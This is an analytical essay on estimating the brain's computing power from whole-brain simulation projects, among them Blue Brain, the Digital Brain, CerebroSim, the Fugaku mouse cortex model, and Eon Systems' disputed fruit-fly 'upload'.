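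The most important objection to Blue Brain, for estimating the brain's computing power, is that it had no theory of which details matter. Its supporters thought including the details was the way to find out. *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* argues that simpler models had failed to explain why synapses of different kinds sit at particular places on a neuron. *A Brief History of Simulation Neuroscience*, a 2019 review, describes an earlier team that built a network of 3,560 multicompartment neurons and came to a similar view, that detailed models were necessary for understanding brain function and making important predictions.

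Researchers can remove parts of a detailed model and see what changes. Markram and colleagues silenced layers and types of neuron in theirs. Silencing the upper layers, for example, pushed the network towards synchronised bursts, and silencing the deeper layers had the opposite effect. Such experiments are useful for finding out what controls the tissue's activity, but they can't show which details a brain needs in order to see or plan, because the intact model did neither.

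### The letter of 2014

On 7 July 2014, European neuroscientists published the *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014). They wrote that the project was "not on course" and had taken an overly narrow approach from the beginning, which had led many laboratories to stay out. The immediate cause was a funding plan for the next phase that removed a neuroscience subproject and its 18 laboratories. The Commission was due to provide about €50 million a year for that phase, and partner projects were due to receive a similar amount, mostly from national funding bodies. The signatories wanted a transparent review. If the review fell short, they wanted the money to go to grants for individual researchers, and they threatened to boycott the partner projects. More than 500 scientists had signed within three days.

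The project's leaders replied that they were "saddened" by a letter that divided the field, according to New Electronics' *Human Brain Project responds to open letter*. They acknowledged that the signatories had important concerns and invited them to discuss the science directly. They also said the project was meant to serve neuroscience, medicine and computing, a much broader aim than Markram's promise of 2009. On 18 July the Commission said it was confident that the project would satisfy the objections, according to European Sources Online's *EC ‘confident’ in human brain project*. The following year, a mediation committee endorsed many of the critics' complaints, and the project dissolved the three-member executive committee to which Markram belonged.

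The letter is good evidence that a large part of the field had lost confidence in the project. It is weak evidence about whether detailed simulation can work, because it deals mainly with governance, openness and the distribution of money, and doesn't cover how many parameters a model needs or what a simulated brain should be able to do. Many signatories also ran laboratories that could have competed for the money if the Commission had redirected it. They could still have been right about the science, but they had an interest in the outcome, as Markram had when he attacked IBM.

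### What the projects delivered

Markram's ten years ended in 2019 without a simulated human brain. The Human Brain Project finished in September 2023. IEEE EMBS's *Mapping the Impossible* describes its aim as laying the technical foundation for a new, computing-based approach to brain research. Consistent with that aim, the project's main legacy is EBRAINS, an online service where researchers share brain atlases, data and modelling software. Blue Brain closed at the end of 2024. Schons, who is sympathetic to brain emulation, writes that Blue Brain advanced useful tools and data, but several of its original goals were harder to reach than expected.

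Blue Brain's largest published model of cortex has 4.2 million neurons with realistic branches, connected by 14.2 billion synapses. It has about 135 times as many neurons as the 2015 model and includes connections between regions, which the 2015 model was too small to contain. But a rat's brain has around 200 million neurons, so the model covers about 2 percent of it. The human brain has 20,000 times as many neurons as the model. Schons also notes that nobody has yet connected a rodent brain model to a simulated body with realistic mechanics, so nobody can yet test whether such a model would behave like a rat.

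The shortfall shows that computing power was only one of the obstacles to a detailed simulation of a human brain. Even with unlimited computing power in 2015, the team would have had to guess the strengths of most kinds of connection in a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex, and it had far less data on human tissue. The shortfall is not good evidence that such a simulation is impossible.

### 10^18 or 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s

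Markram has estimated that a very detailed simulation of the human brain would need about 10^18 FLOP/s, and that a molecular simulation in real time would need about 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s, or 400 billion times as much. For a brain of 86 billion neurons, the first estimate comes to about 12 million FLOP/s per neuron and the second to about 5 × 10^18, which is more than the first estimate for the entire brain.

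The difference arises because a multicompartment model tracks averages instead of individual channel proteins. For each stretch of branch, it tracks the fraction of channels of a given kind that are open, using an equation for how that fraction changes with the voltage. This is enough if only the behaviour of the whole group affects the neuron, and if a few more equations can summarise the chemistry inside the cell. A molecular simulation avoids these assumptions by calculating how the molecules themselves move and react, which requires vastly more objects and much shorter time steps.

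Blue Brain's results give the averages some support, because many of its simulated neurons responded realistically to stimuli the team had not used to fit them. Those tests covered electrical responses over short periods, so they provide little evidence about the slower changes in proteins that memory may depend on.

The lower figure is uncertain. If a neuron has 300 compartments and the program updates each of them every 0.1 milliseconds, as in the rough calculation for IBM's model, it makes 3 million updates a second per neuron. At 12 million FLOP/s per neuron, that allows four operations per update and leaves none for synapses. A compartment with several kinds of ion channel needs far more. At 100 operations per update, the total for the brain would be about 3 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Markram's remark about laptops implies even more. A laptop of 2009 could do roughly 10^10 FLOP/s, so one for every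 neuron would come to nearly 10^21 FLOP/s.

Some evidence supports a figure near 10^18 FLOP/s. Schons says that a model neuron and its synapses usually need between 1 and 10 million operations a second, which comes to at most 9 × 10^17 for the whole brain. But many of the models he reviews use point neurons. Modha's figure of about 10^18 was also for point neurons and was based on a computer's peak speed, so its agreement with Markram's is mostly a coincidence. For neurons as detailed as Blue Brain's, running in real time, 10^19 to 10^21 FLOP/s seems more realistic. Though large, this correction is tiny compared with the gap between either figure and the molecular one.

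### Stanford's digital twin

On 2 November 2026, Stanford University's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute announced the Stanford Digital Brain Project, another attempt to model a whole human brain, this time as a "digital twin". According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team plans to scan roughly 100 people over five years, collect about 14,000 hours of data, and train an AI model on it. That is around 140 hours per person. The venture capitalist Mark Stevens and his wife Mary are paying for the project, with additional money from the philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai. Stanford has not disclosed the amount.

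The project will model recordings of brain activity, not neurons. It will use two methods. Functional MRI measures the flow and oxygenation of blood, which change over seconds as nearby neurons become more or less active. Even with the powerful 7-tesla scanner the team will use, each point in an image typically covers thousands of neurons. Magnetoencephalography detects the magnetic fields that large groups of neurons produce when they are active together. It tracks activity much faster than functional MRI but locates it less precisely. A model trained on these signals can learn to predict what the scanners will record, but it will contain no spikes, synapses or connectome unless the team adds them from another source.

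At Stanford, "digital twin" has previously referred to a more detailed model. *Building AI simulations of the human brain*, a podcast episode from the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute, introduces a digital twin of the mouse visual cortex created by the Stanford researcher Andreas Tolias. The model predicts the responses of individual neurons, which experimenters can record in mice using methods too invasive for healthy human volunteers.

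The Transmitter reports that questions remain about the human project's scientific usefulness and feasibility. Usefulness is harder to judge in advance. A model that predicts scans well could help researchers choose experiments or compare healthy and diseased brains without explaining how neurons produce the activity. The computing power it needs would depend on the resolution of the scans and the design of the AI model, so researchers could not use it to decide between Markram's two figures.

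## Simulations with as many neurons as a human brain

Stanford's digital twin will predict brain scans without simulating any neurons. Two Chinese teams have instead used scans to wire models with 86 billion point neurons, the usual count for a human brain. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) describes the first model, the Digital Brain, from Fudan University in Shanghai. The paper appeared as a preprint and then, in December 2024, in Nature Computational Science. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes the second model, from Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou, which has about twice as many synapses as the Digital Brain.

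A third large simulation, from November 2025, covers only a mouse's cortex. It has almost 10,000 times fewer neurons than the other two, but its neurons have branches. The Allen Institute and a group in Tokyo ran it on Fugaku, Japan's flagship supercomputer. Their announcement, *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (University of Electro-Communications, 2025), describes it as a "virtual copy of a whole mouse cortex".

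| | Digital Brain | Mouse cortex on Fugaku | CerebroSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 86 billion | 9 million | 86 billion |
| Synapses | 47.8 trillion | 26 billion | 100 trillion |
| Neuron model | Leaky integrate-and-fire | Multicompartment, with hundreds of compartments | Leaky integrate-and-fire |
| Source of wiring | Scans of one person, filled in at random | Allen Institute databases on mouse cells and connections | Scans, filled in at random |
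| Learning | None | None | None |
| Machine | 14,012 graphics processors (GPUs) | Fugaku, 145,728 nodes | LineShine, 18,432 nodes |
| Real-time factor | 65 to 119 | 32 | Not stated |
| Validation | Fit to one person's scans, and a test with 30 pictures | None in the announcement | Simulated normal and epileptic activity, compared by eye |

Models of this size date back to at least October 2005, when Eugene Izhikevich finished simulating 100 billion neurons, according to *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models*. Japan's RIKEN research institute describes a later model with 45 billion neurons, about half the human count, as the world's first human-scale simulation. In *Digital Twin Brain*, an earlier paper on the Fudan model, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) dismissed the wiring of previous giant networks as a "toy in science" because it had nothing to do with a human brain. The Fudan team's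 main claim to novelty is therefore that it used scans of a real person to shape the wiring.

### From a scan to 100 trillion synapses

CerebroSim's wiring starts with magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which divides the brain into small cubes called voxels. The model has 18,432 voxels in the cortex and 1,536 in the rest of the brain. One type of scan shows how much of each voxel is grey matter, the tissue that contains most of the neurons' cell bodies. The team assigned neurons to voxels in proportion to the amount of grey matter, which put 16 billion neurons in the cortex and 70 billion elsewhere.

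A second type, diffusion MRI, tracks the movement of water, which flows more easily along nerve fibres than across them. The team used this to estimate how strongly each pair of voxels is connected. It then divided each estimate by the total for the sending voxel to get a probability. If 2 percent of a voxel's total goes to another voxel, about 2 percent of its outgoing connections should end there.

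The scans show nothing about individual neurons, so the team filled each voxel with a standard circuit of excitatory and inhibitory leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. Each neuron also receives random background spikes, which stand in for input that the model leaves out. The program picks the individual synapses at random and draws each one's weight and delay from a bell curve. These values never change. Feng and colleagues left out plasticity because they thought the biological evidence was too thin to set learning rules for the whole brain.

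The Digital Brain uses nearly the same method, but without delays, and little of its wiring comes from the scan. The scanned brain belonged to Jianfeng Feng, the paper's corresponding author, and filled 23,863 voxels, each a cube 3 millimetres across. The model placed more than 800,000 neurons in a typical voxel of cortex. The scan found connections between only about 0.72 percent of the possible pairs of voxels, so it supplied roughly 4 million connection strengths, and the program had to generate 47.8 trillion synapses. Diffusion scans also cannot show in which direction a fibre carries signals, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge.

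The team may have counted every connection twice in its reported synapse total. It gave neurons in the cortex an average of 1,000 inputs each, and those in the cerebellum 100. Multiplying these averages by the number of neurons in each region gives about 23.9 trillion connections, exactly half of the reported total. The model has fast and slow receptors for both excitatory and inhibitory signals, which could explain the doubling. Both totals are below the usual range for a human brain, 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. CerebroSim's 100 trillion is at the bottom of that range.

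The mouse model also relies on statistics, because nobody has a complete connectome of a mouse's cortex. The model's 86 regions and their connections come from the Allen Institute's atlas, and its neurons come from the institute's database of cell types.

### Why random synapses contain no memories

If brains store what they learn in lasting changes to synaptic weights, learning a new face strengthens certain synapses, and which ones depends on the person's experience. MRI cannot detect such changes. A program that draws weights from a bell curve may get their average and spread right, but it assigns them to synapses without regard to the person's experience, so it would not reproduce what the person has learned.

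If the team ran the program again with different random numbers, practically every synapse in the new network would be different. By the team's own criteria, the second network would be just as good a model of the same brain.

To save memory, CerebroSim regenerates a neuron's synapses each time the neuron spikes instead of storing them. Computers usually produce "random" numbers with a formula that starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. When a neuron spikes, the program calculates a seed from the neuron's identification number and a few other values, and uses it to generate the list of receiving neurons, weights and delays. It delivers the spike and discards the list, then generates the same list the next time the neuron spikes.

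In a test on 144 nodes (the separate computers that make up a supercomputer), regeneration and a more compact index together reduced memory use to 21.8 percent of the original. The index alone had reduced it to 65 percent. Regeneration works only because the synapses contain so little information that a short program, one seed and the scan data can recreate all of them, which would be impossible for a person's memories. It also rules out ordinary learning, because a strengthened synapse would return to its original weight the next time the program regenerated it.

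Feng and colleagues do not say whether the full run used regeneration. It could have run without it, since the 18,432 nodes have 10.6 petabytes of memory in total, or 106 bytes per synapse, compared with about 14 bytes in IBM's cat-scale run. A shortage of memory is therefore probably not why the model left out learning, and the team's own explanation, a lack of biological data, is believable.

Accounts differ on whether the Digital Brain stores information about individual synapses. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) says it does not, but the Fudan team describes loading tables that list which neurons connect to which. The Digital Brain's graphics processors had 16 gigabytes of memory each, which together provided less than 5 bytes for each reported synapse. That is enough to identify a receiving neuron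 but leaves almost no room for a separate weight, so many synapses may share weights. The mouse run did not need to regenerate synapse data, because Fugaku has well over 100,000 bytes of memory for each of the model's synapses.

### What the teams compared with real brains

To show that CerebroSim produces sensible activity, Feng and colleagues plotted the spikes of 5,638 neurons from four voxels in the area that processes touch. With normal settings, the neurons fired steadily. With settings meant to represent epilepsy, the firing of the excitatory neurons was more clustered and irregular. The team judged the plots by eye and did not compare them with recordings from patients or healthy people. It also acknowledges an "apparent mismatch" between the output of such simulations and functional MRI, and presents this as a promising direction for research. These limitations are hard to reconcile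 with the paper's abstract, which says the simulator makes human-brain models practical for studying brain disorders.

Even a close match to average activity would reveal little about whether a model's individual synaptic weights are right. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) reviews work on a widely used model of the cortex beneath one square millimetre of brain surface. The model has about 100,000 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and a billion synapses, and it reproduces the irregular firing and typical firing rates of real cortex. Its synaptic weights are drawn from bell curves. When researchers replaced each weight with the average of its curve, the correlations between the neurons' spikes stayed the same. A theory that tracks only whole populations of neurons can also predict much of the model's activity.

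The Digital Brain has better evidence, because its team compared it with recordings. The team began with a smaller model of 200 million neurons with 100 synapses each. As this model ran, an algorithm repeatedly adjusted the strengths of its synapses so that the simulated blood-oxygen signal followed the one in Feng's resting scan. The average correlation across voxels reached 0.93. This shows that the model is flexible enough to follow the scan, but it isn't a prediction, because the algorithm used the same scan to adjust the synapses. For the full model, the team drew new strengths from the distributions it had found. The 0.93 correlation therefore comes from a network with 430 times fewer neurons than the full model.

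In the second, harder test, the subject looked at 30 pictures during a scan and rated how pleasant each one was from 0 to 10. The team adjusted the input to the model's primary visual area until activity there had a correlation of 0.98 with the scan. The team then left the rest of the model at its resting settings and checked whether the signal spread as it had in the real brain. The correlation averaged 0.53 over the whole brain, ranging from 0.79 in the cerebellum to 0.35 in the brainstem. Regions with more connections to the visual area tended to match better, which is some evidence that the scan-based wiring contributed to the match.

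The team also trained a simple statistical model to predict the subject's ratings from his real brain activity, and then gave it the simulated activity instead. The predicted ratings had a correlation of 0.575 with the real ones, which accounts for about a third of their variation. But the simulation's input came from the subject's own visual cortex, which had already processed the pictures, so the result shows only that the simulation preserved some of the information in that input. The test was also small, with one subject and 30 pictures.

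Felix Wang and James Aimone of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, who were not involved in the work, reviewed it for the journal in *On the path toward brain-scale simulations* (2024). They credited the work as the first simulation of its size to combine measured biological constraints with a cognitive task, but noted that its neurons were simplified and all of one kind, and that the experiments could "only paint the brain in broad strokes". Lu and colleagues also caution that a fit to blood-oxygen signals is of limited use for validating the model. Their list of omissions includes delays, many types of receptor and ion channel, and the changes in weights that produce learning.

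Anton Arkhipov, who led the Allen Institute's part of the mouse cortex work, told the technology news site GeekWire that a simulation can run well on a supercomputer and still be incomplete or inaccurate. The model has no plasticity, no neuromodulators and no detailed sensory input. According to the *Publication* page for Neulite, the project's software, it uses "perisomatic" neurons. In such neurons, the ion channels that produce spikes are only at the cell body, and the branches (dendrites) conduct current passively. The model can therefore represent where on a dendrite an input arrives, but not the local spikes that real dendrites produce.

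### One percent of peak speed

During its main run, CerebroSim sustained 24.44 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Each of LineShine's nodes has a peak speed of 120.6 × 10^12 FLOP/s, so the 18,432 nodes could in principle do

18,432 × 120.6 × 10^12 ≈ 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s

The simulation used about 1.1 percent of that. Feng and colleagues cite an estimate of 7.31 × 10^15 FLOP/s for the mouse simulation, which is less than 2 percent of what Fugaku can do.

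Most of the remaining capacity is idle because spikes are awkward for supercomputers to handle. A neuron's synapses lead to receiving neurons whose data are scattered across the machine's memory. For each receiving neuron, the processor fetches a value, does a little arithmetic and stores the result, and fetching takes much longer than the arithmetic. The messages between nodes are also too small. They averaged 357 bytes in CerebroSim, whereas the network works efficiently with messages of several thousand bytes.

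CerebroSim's program bundles small messages together and sends each spike during the delay before it is due to arrive. The program kept 91 percent of its efficiency as the team went from 144 nodes to 18,432 and enlarged the model in proportion, which suggests that memory access was a bigger obstacle than the network in the final run. Some of the shortfall from peak speed may also arise because processors reach their peak on large blocks of regular arithmetic, and this model has little of that. Lu and colleagues also found in 2023 that memory and communication limited the Digital Brain more than computation did, and Zanichelli and colleagues say the same of mammalian-scale simulations in general.

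It would be easy to take 24.44 × 10^15 FLOP/s as the computing power needed to run the model. But that number is the rate at which the machine worked, and the cost of running the model in real time also depends on how slow the simulation was:

real-time cost = sustained FLOP/s × real-time factor

Feng and colleagues do not state how many seconds of brain activity they simulated, so nobody can calculate the real-time factor from their paper. They report that the computation took around 2,900 seconds, which at the sustained rate is about 7 × 10^19 FLOP in total. Real-time simulation would therefore need about 7 × 10^19 FLOP/s if the run covered one second of brain activity, but only 7 × 10^17 FLOP/s if it covered 100 seconds.

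Lu and colleagues report that the Digital Brain took 65 seconds to simulate one second when its neurons fired 7 times a second on average, and 119 seconds when they fired 30 times. Wang and Aimone put the computing power of the machine it ran on at roughly a tenth of an exascale machine's, or about 10^17 FLOP/s. Multiplying by 65 suggests that running in real time would take 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s, but this assumes that the processors worked at full speed throughout. With a time step of one millisecond and 7 spikes a second per neuron, the model has to make about 4 × 10^14 updates of neurons and synapses for each simulated second. At 20 operations per update, that is less than 10^16 FLOP, so the estimate based on the machine is several hundred times higher than the one based on the model.

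The mouse cortex simulation sustained an estimated 7.31 × 10^15 FLOP/s and ran 32 times slower than real time. Running it in real time would therefore take about 2.3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, or 2.6 × 10^10 per neuron. Scaled up to the 16 billion neurons of the human cortex, that would be about 4 × 10^20 FLOP/s. This is probably too high. If each neuron has 300 compartments and the program updates them every 0.1 milliseconds, the estimate implies nearly 9,000 operations each time a compartment is updated, many more than the equations should require. Either the estimated rate is wrong or a better program could avoid much of the work. Even if the estimate is ten times too high, neurons with branches would still need thousands of times more computation than the Digital Brain's simple ones.

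The same trade-off appears in the number of neurons per processor core. CerebroSim ran on 11.2 million cores, with about 7,700 neurons on each. The mouse run used about 7 million cores for 9 million neurons, little more than one neuron per core.

### Projections for larger models

Increasing the Digital Brain's synapses tenfold, to nearly 5 × 10^14, would take about nine times as much hardware by the team's own measurements, or around 126,000 graphics processors of the kind it used. Wang and Aimone concluded that the largest supercomputers were already close to what a model with every synapse would need, as long as the neurons stayed simple. They expected that simulating learning and the neurons' branches would greatly increase the hardware needed, though they called their estimates speculative.

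Speed matters as well as size, because many diseases develop over weeks or months. At the Digital Brain's best speed, one simulated week would take 65 weeks. Wang and Aimone argue that simulations should ideally run much faster than real time.

Others have made projections for particular machines. Arkhipov expects that a detailed model of a macaque's brain, with 6 billion neurons, could fit on Fugaku. Golosio and colleagues calculated that their simulator could handle a network roughly the size of the human cortex, with 20 billion point neurons and 10^14 synapses, on the European exascale supercomputer JUPITER. They based this on trial runs in which a few processors built their share of a large network without simulating any activity, so the projection covers whether the model would fit in memory but not how fast it would run.

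Jun Igarashi of RIKEN has made some of the most systematic projections. In 2019 his group ran a model of a sheet of cortex with 6.04 billion neurons on Japan's K computer. In *Large-Scale Simulation of a Layered Cortical Sheet of Spiking Network Model* (2019), Igarashi, Yamaura and Yamazaki predicted that the exascale computers of the 2020s would be able to simulate the whole human brain with realistic networks of spiking neurons. The prediction was good with respect to the number of neurons.

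Igarashi's 2025 paper, *Future projections for mammalian whole-brain simulations based on technological trends in related fields*, sets a stricter standard by extrapolating trends in both supercomputers and the data a model needs: cell types, connectomes and recordings of activity. He expected a cellular-level simulation of a whole mouse brain around 2034, a marmoset brain around 2044, and a human brain later than that. Within about a year, CerebroSim had as many neurons as a human brain, but it used no human connectome or recordings of individual neurons, so it does not refute his forecast. His dates assume these trends continue, and a new method of mapping brains could bring them forward.

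Forecasts for an emulation are later still, and vary more. In the survey reported in *What are memories made of*, neuroscientists gave the years by which they were 50 percent confident that someone would have emulated a whole brain. The median answers were 2045 for the worm *C. elegans*, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. For a human, the median answers at 10 and 90 percent confidence were 2075 and 2200. The Allen Institute was much more optimistic in May 2026. It suggested that a human emulation was "likely a few decades away" and that fruit fly and larval zebrafish emulations could arrive in three to eight years. The institute works on such models itself, so it knows more about recent progress but also has a reason to be hopeful.

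## The 2026 claim to have uploaded a fruit fly

Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, announced a fruit fly emulation two months before the Allen Institute gave its estimate for one. On 8 March 2026, Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, posted a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean itself and then eats. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) called it "a real uploaded animal" and said it had "91% behavior accuracy". The fly contains a simulation based on a real connectome, but the simulation controls much less of its behaviour than most viewers probably assumed. The 91 percent almost certainly comes from tests of an earlier model that had no body.

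Andregg listed four ingredients: the map of connections, the number of synapses in each connection, a classification of neurons as excitatory or inhibitory, and leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. He took the result as evidence that the wiring holds much of the information and the neuron model matters less. If that were also true of human brains, forecasters could base their estimates of the brain's computing power on point neurons and ignore the much greater computation needed to simulate neurons with branches.

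Alex Wissner-Gross, one of Eon's founders, had posted a version of the video a couple of days earlier. In an extract reprinted by Human Progress, he wrote that the behaviours were "driven by the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics". According to The Verge's *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), Eon wants to emulate a whole mouse brain within two years.

Eon Systems' technical post of 10 March, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is far more cautious. The team calls the fly a work in progress, assembled from models that other groups had already published, and says nobody should treat the result as proof that structure alone is enough to recover everything a fly does.

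### Where the parts came from

The wiring came from FlyWire, a consortium that in 2024 finished mapping the brain of an adult female fly, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues had turned that wiring map into a running model of point neurons in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024). Philip Shiu has since become Eon's head of engineering. The table lists what each part adds to the demonstration.

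| Part | Origin | What it adds | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring | FlyWire connectome | Which neurons connect, and through how many synapses | No measured synaptic strengths |
| Brain activity | Model by Shiu and colleagues | Carries signals from sensory neurons to output neurons | No learning, hunger or neuromodulators |
| Vision | Separate model of the fly's motion-detecting circuits | Activity in the visual system | Barely affects behaviour |
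| Body | NeuroMechFly, based on an X-ray scan of a fly | 87 joints, physics and ready-made control programs | No nerve cord |
| Link from brain to body | Set by hand at Eon | Turns the activity of a few neurons into commands | Omits most of the neurons that carry commands in a real fly |

The parts run in a loop. When the virtual fly touches sugar or collects virtual dust, the program activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model. It then simulates 15 milliseconds of brain activity and reads a few output neurons. oDN1 sets the forward speed, DNa01 and DNa02 set the turning, aDN1 starts grooming, and MN9 starts feeding. The body then moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what it senses in the next cycle. Eon Systems concedes that the 15-millisecond interval may be too long for some behaviours.

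The brain model sets only a speed and a direction. A control program, previously trained to imitate walking flies, works out how to move the six legs. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the ventral nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, do that work. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay in the newsletter Preserving Hope, explains that the demonstration includes none of these neurons.

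Eon compares its method to predicting a car's path from the steering wheel, accelerator and brake, without simulating the engine. That is a reasonable way to predict where a car will go. But the fly's gait, which may impress viewers, corresponds to the engine, and Eon did not derive it from the connectome.

The link itself is the least biological part. More than 1,000 descending neurons carry signals from a fly's brain to its nerve cord, often acting in groups, but Eon reads only a handful of them. Nobody has measured how strongly each one should affect, for example, turning speed, so the team chose the values "somewhat arbitrarily", in its own words. Eon calls the visual activity "decorative" because it doesn't substantially influence what the fly does.

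### What the 91 percent measures

Shiu's model uses the same few constants for every neuron. The voltage follows the usual leaky integrate-and-fire equation, with a time constant of 20 milliseconds. In place of an injected current, each neuron has an input *g* that arrives through its synapses and quickly fades:

dg/dt = −g / 5 ms

A model neuron rests at −52 millivolts and spikes at −45. When another neuron spikes, *g* changes by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse between the two, rising if the sender is excitatory and falling if it is inhibitory. By these equations, about 160 excitatory synapses have to act at once to make a resting neuron spike. The 0.275 is the model's only free parameter. The other constants come from earlier studies. Whether a neuron is excitatory or inhibitory depends on its transmitter, which a machine-learning program infers from electron-microscope images.

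Shiu and colleagues tested the model mainly on feeding, because the whole pathway from taste neurons to the motor neurons of the proboscis (the fly's feeding tube) lies within the brain. They activated neurons in the model, noted which others fired, and compared the results with experiments on real flies. In many of those experiments they used light to switch chosen neurons on or off. Of the 164 predictions they could check, 91 percent were right.

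Andregg did not explain his figure, and it does not appear in Eon's technical post, but this is the obvious source. The 91 percent is therefore a score for predictions about which neurons respond to a stimulus, or cause or prevent a simple movement. It does not measure how closely the virtual fly's walking, grooming or foraging resembles a real fly's, and neither Andregg's thread nor the technical post includes that comparison.

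The score also depends heavily on one easy test. The team activated 106 types of neuron, one at a time, and checked whether the fly extended its proboscis:

| | Proboscis extended | Proboscis did not extend |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 | 91 |

The model was right for 101 of the 106 types, or 95 percent, which is probably the source of the "95% accuracy" that Wissner-Gross cited. But most neurons have no effect on the proboscis, so predicting "no extension" every time would have been right for 92 types, or 87 percent. The model found 10 of the 14 types that do cause extension, with only one false alarm, which is more informative than its overall accuracy. Shiu and colleagues acknowledged the problem and reported that accuracy falls to 84 percent without this test.

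Even 84 percent is impressive for such a simple model, and some of the predictions were surprising. Researchers had thought one group of taste neurons, Ir94e, attracted flies to food. The model predicted that these neurons would inhibit feeding but would not stop a fly from responding to very strong sugar. Both predictions held when the team activated the neurons in real flies. In the grooming circuit, two groups of touch neurons connect directly to the same cell, through 103 and 78 synapses. The model predicted that only the first group would activate it strongly, and imaging confirmed this.

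The team also shuffled the strengths of the connections at random. Stimulating the sugar neurons activated MN9 in every run with the real strengths, but in only one run out of 100 with shuffled strengths. This is good evidence that the wiring matters for feeding, although it doesn't show that wiring is enough for anything more complicated.

The model's neurons never fire without input, so inhibiting a quiet neuron has no effect. In a real brain, one neuron can make another fire by silencing a third that was inhibiting it. The model can't reproduce this, which Shiu and colleagues suspect is why it wrongly predicted that a cell type called Phantom would not trigger feeding. The model also failed on Usnea, a cell type that seems to work partly by releasing neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that the model leaves out. The researchers conclude that the model will do badly in circuits with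 a lot of background inhibition or neuromodulation.

### Objections and replies

Kenneth Hayworth, a connectome researcher who has long advocated preserving human brains for future uploading, called the video misleading in a statement on X. In his view, fly researchers mainly lack a catalogue of the electrical and molecular behaviour of each type of neuron and synapse, and completing one could take years or decades. He also accused Eon of trying to raise money from naive investors by claiming a result that the field had not yet achieved.

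Aran Nayebi, who studies machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, told The Verge that Eon was "not even close" to capturing the fly's brain, because it had the connections between cells but not the neurotransmitters or the strengths of the connections. This is a little too harsh, since Shiu's model includes inferred neurotransmitters and uses the number of synapses as a stand-in for strength. But Nayebi is right that nobody measured the strengths. Two connections with the same number of synapses can have different effects in a real fly, but in the model they differ only if one is excitatory and the other inhibitory.

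The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026) concentrates on the body. The foundation, which promotes brain emulation and is developing its own tests for it, argues that a body with built-in walking and grooming can hide a brain model's failures, because even a noisy or badly timed signal can produce a clean step. It also thinks the virtual world may be so simple that only one action makes sense at any moment, so the fly would never have to make a decision.

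*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* suggests replacing the connectome with a script that makes the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk. The video would look much the same. NeuroMechFly's developers had already published a video of their virtual fly doing a similar task without a connectome.

This is the most serious objection, but it doesn't mean the connectome does nothing. For the fly to groom, a signal has to travel from the touch neurons to aDN1 through simulated synapses, and Shiu's shuffling test suggests that most random networks would fail to deliver the corresponding signal for feeding. So the wiring probably sends the signals to the right places, but the task is too easy to show much more than that.

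Other scientists objected to the lack of evidence. Shahab Bakhtiari of the University of Montreal told The Verge that the technical post came late and was still not enough to validate the claims. He wanted the code and enough detail for others to repeat the work. Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard Medical School, said Eon should have compared its simulated fly with real data using clearly defined measures, and added that the simulated fly does not fly.

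Andregg stood by the word "uploaded". He told The Verge that the fly "isn't a perfect replica", that uploading comes in levels, and that nobody yet knows how much biology an upload has to include. He also said that he and his collaborators think the fly is conscious in a limited sense, but he offered no test for this. He had been more careful in his original thread, where he wrote that nobody knows what the fly experiences. He had also mentioned two important limitations there: the fly cannot form long-term memories, and the team could not trace the real motor neurons because nobody had scanned the body.

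Distinguishing levels of uploading is sensible, but it doesn't justify the announcement. As *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* points out, if any model that uses part of a connectome counts as a partial upload, Shiu's model was already one in 2024, before Eon gave it a body. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Shiu himself agreed that the system is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model.

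The system is a simulation, not an emulation, because nobody has shown that its internal activity matches a fly's while the fly walks, grooms or forages. The Carboncopies Foundation proposes tests such as whether the model reproduces the activity of the fly's internal compass, a group of neurons that tracks which way the animal is facing, and whether it contains the memories of a particular fly. Eon's model would fail the memory test, since its synapse strengths are estimated from synapse counts and never change.

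### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Bing Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, had been working since December 2025 on an experiment relevant to Eon's claim. About two weeks after Eon's announcement, her team posted a preprint, *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026), which eLife published with reviews in August. The team gave a virtual fly the connectome of a worm, deliberately building a model that made no biological sense, to see whether it could still walk like a fly.

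The team simulated the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* and based the strength of each connection on its number of synapses. The fly's body had 148 sensors for the position and movement of its legs and body. The program mixed their signals at random and fed them into the worm's 82 sensory neurons, without trying to match sensors to suitable neurons. An artificial neural network then turned the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for 42 actuators in the fly's legs.

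The team trained only this last network and kept the worm's connections fixed. They used deep reinforcement learning, in which the program tries out movements, scores them by how closely the joints follow recordings of real flies, and adjusts the network to raise the score. After training, the virtual fly walked with realistic joint angles and leg coordination, although worms have no legs.

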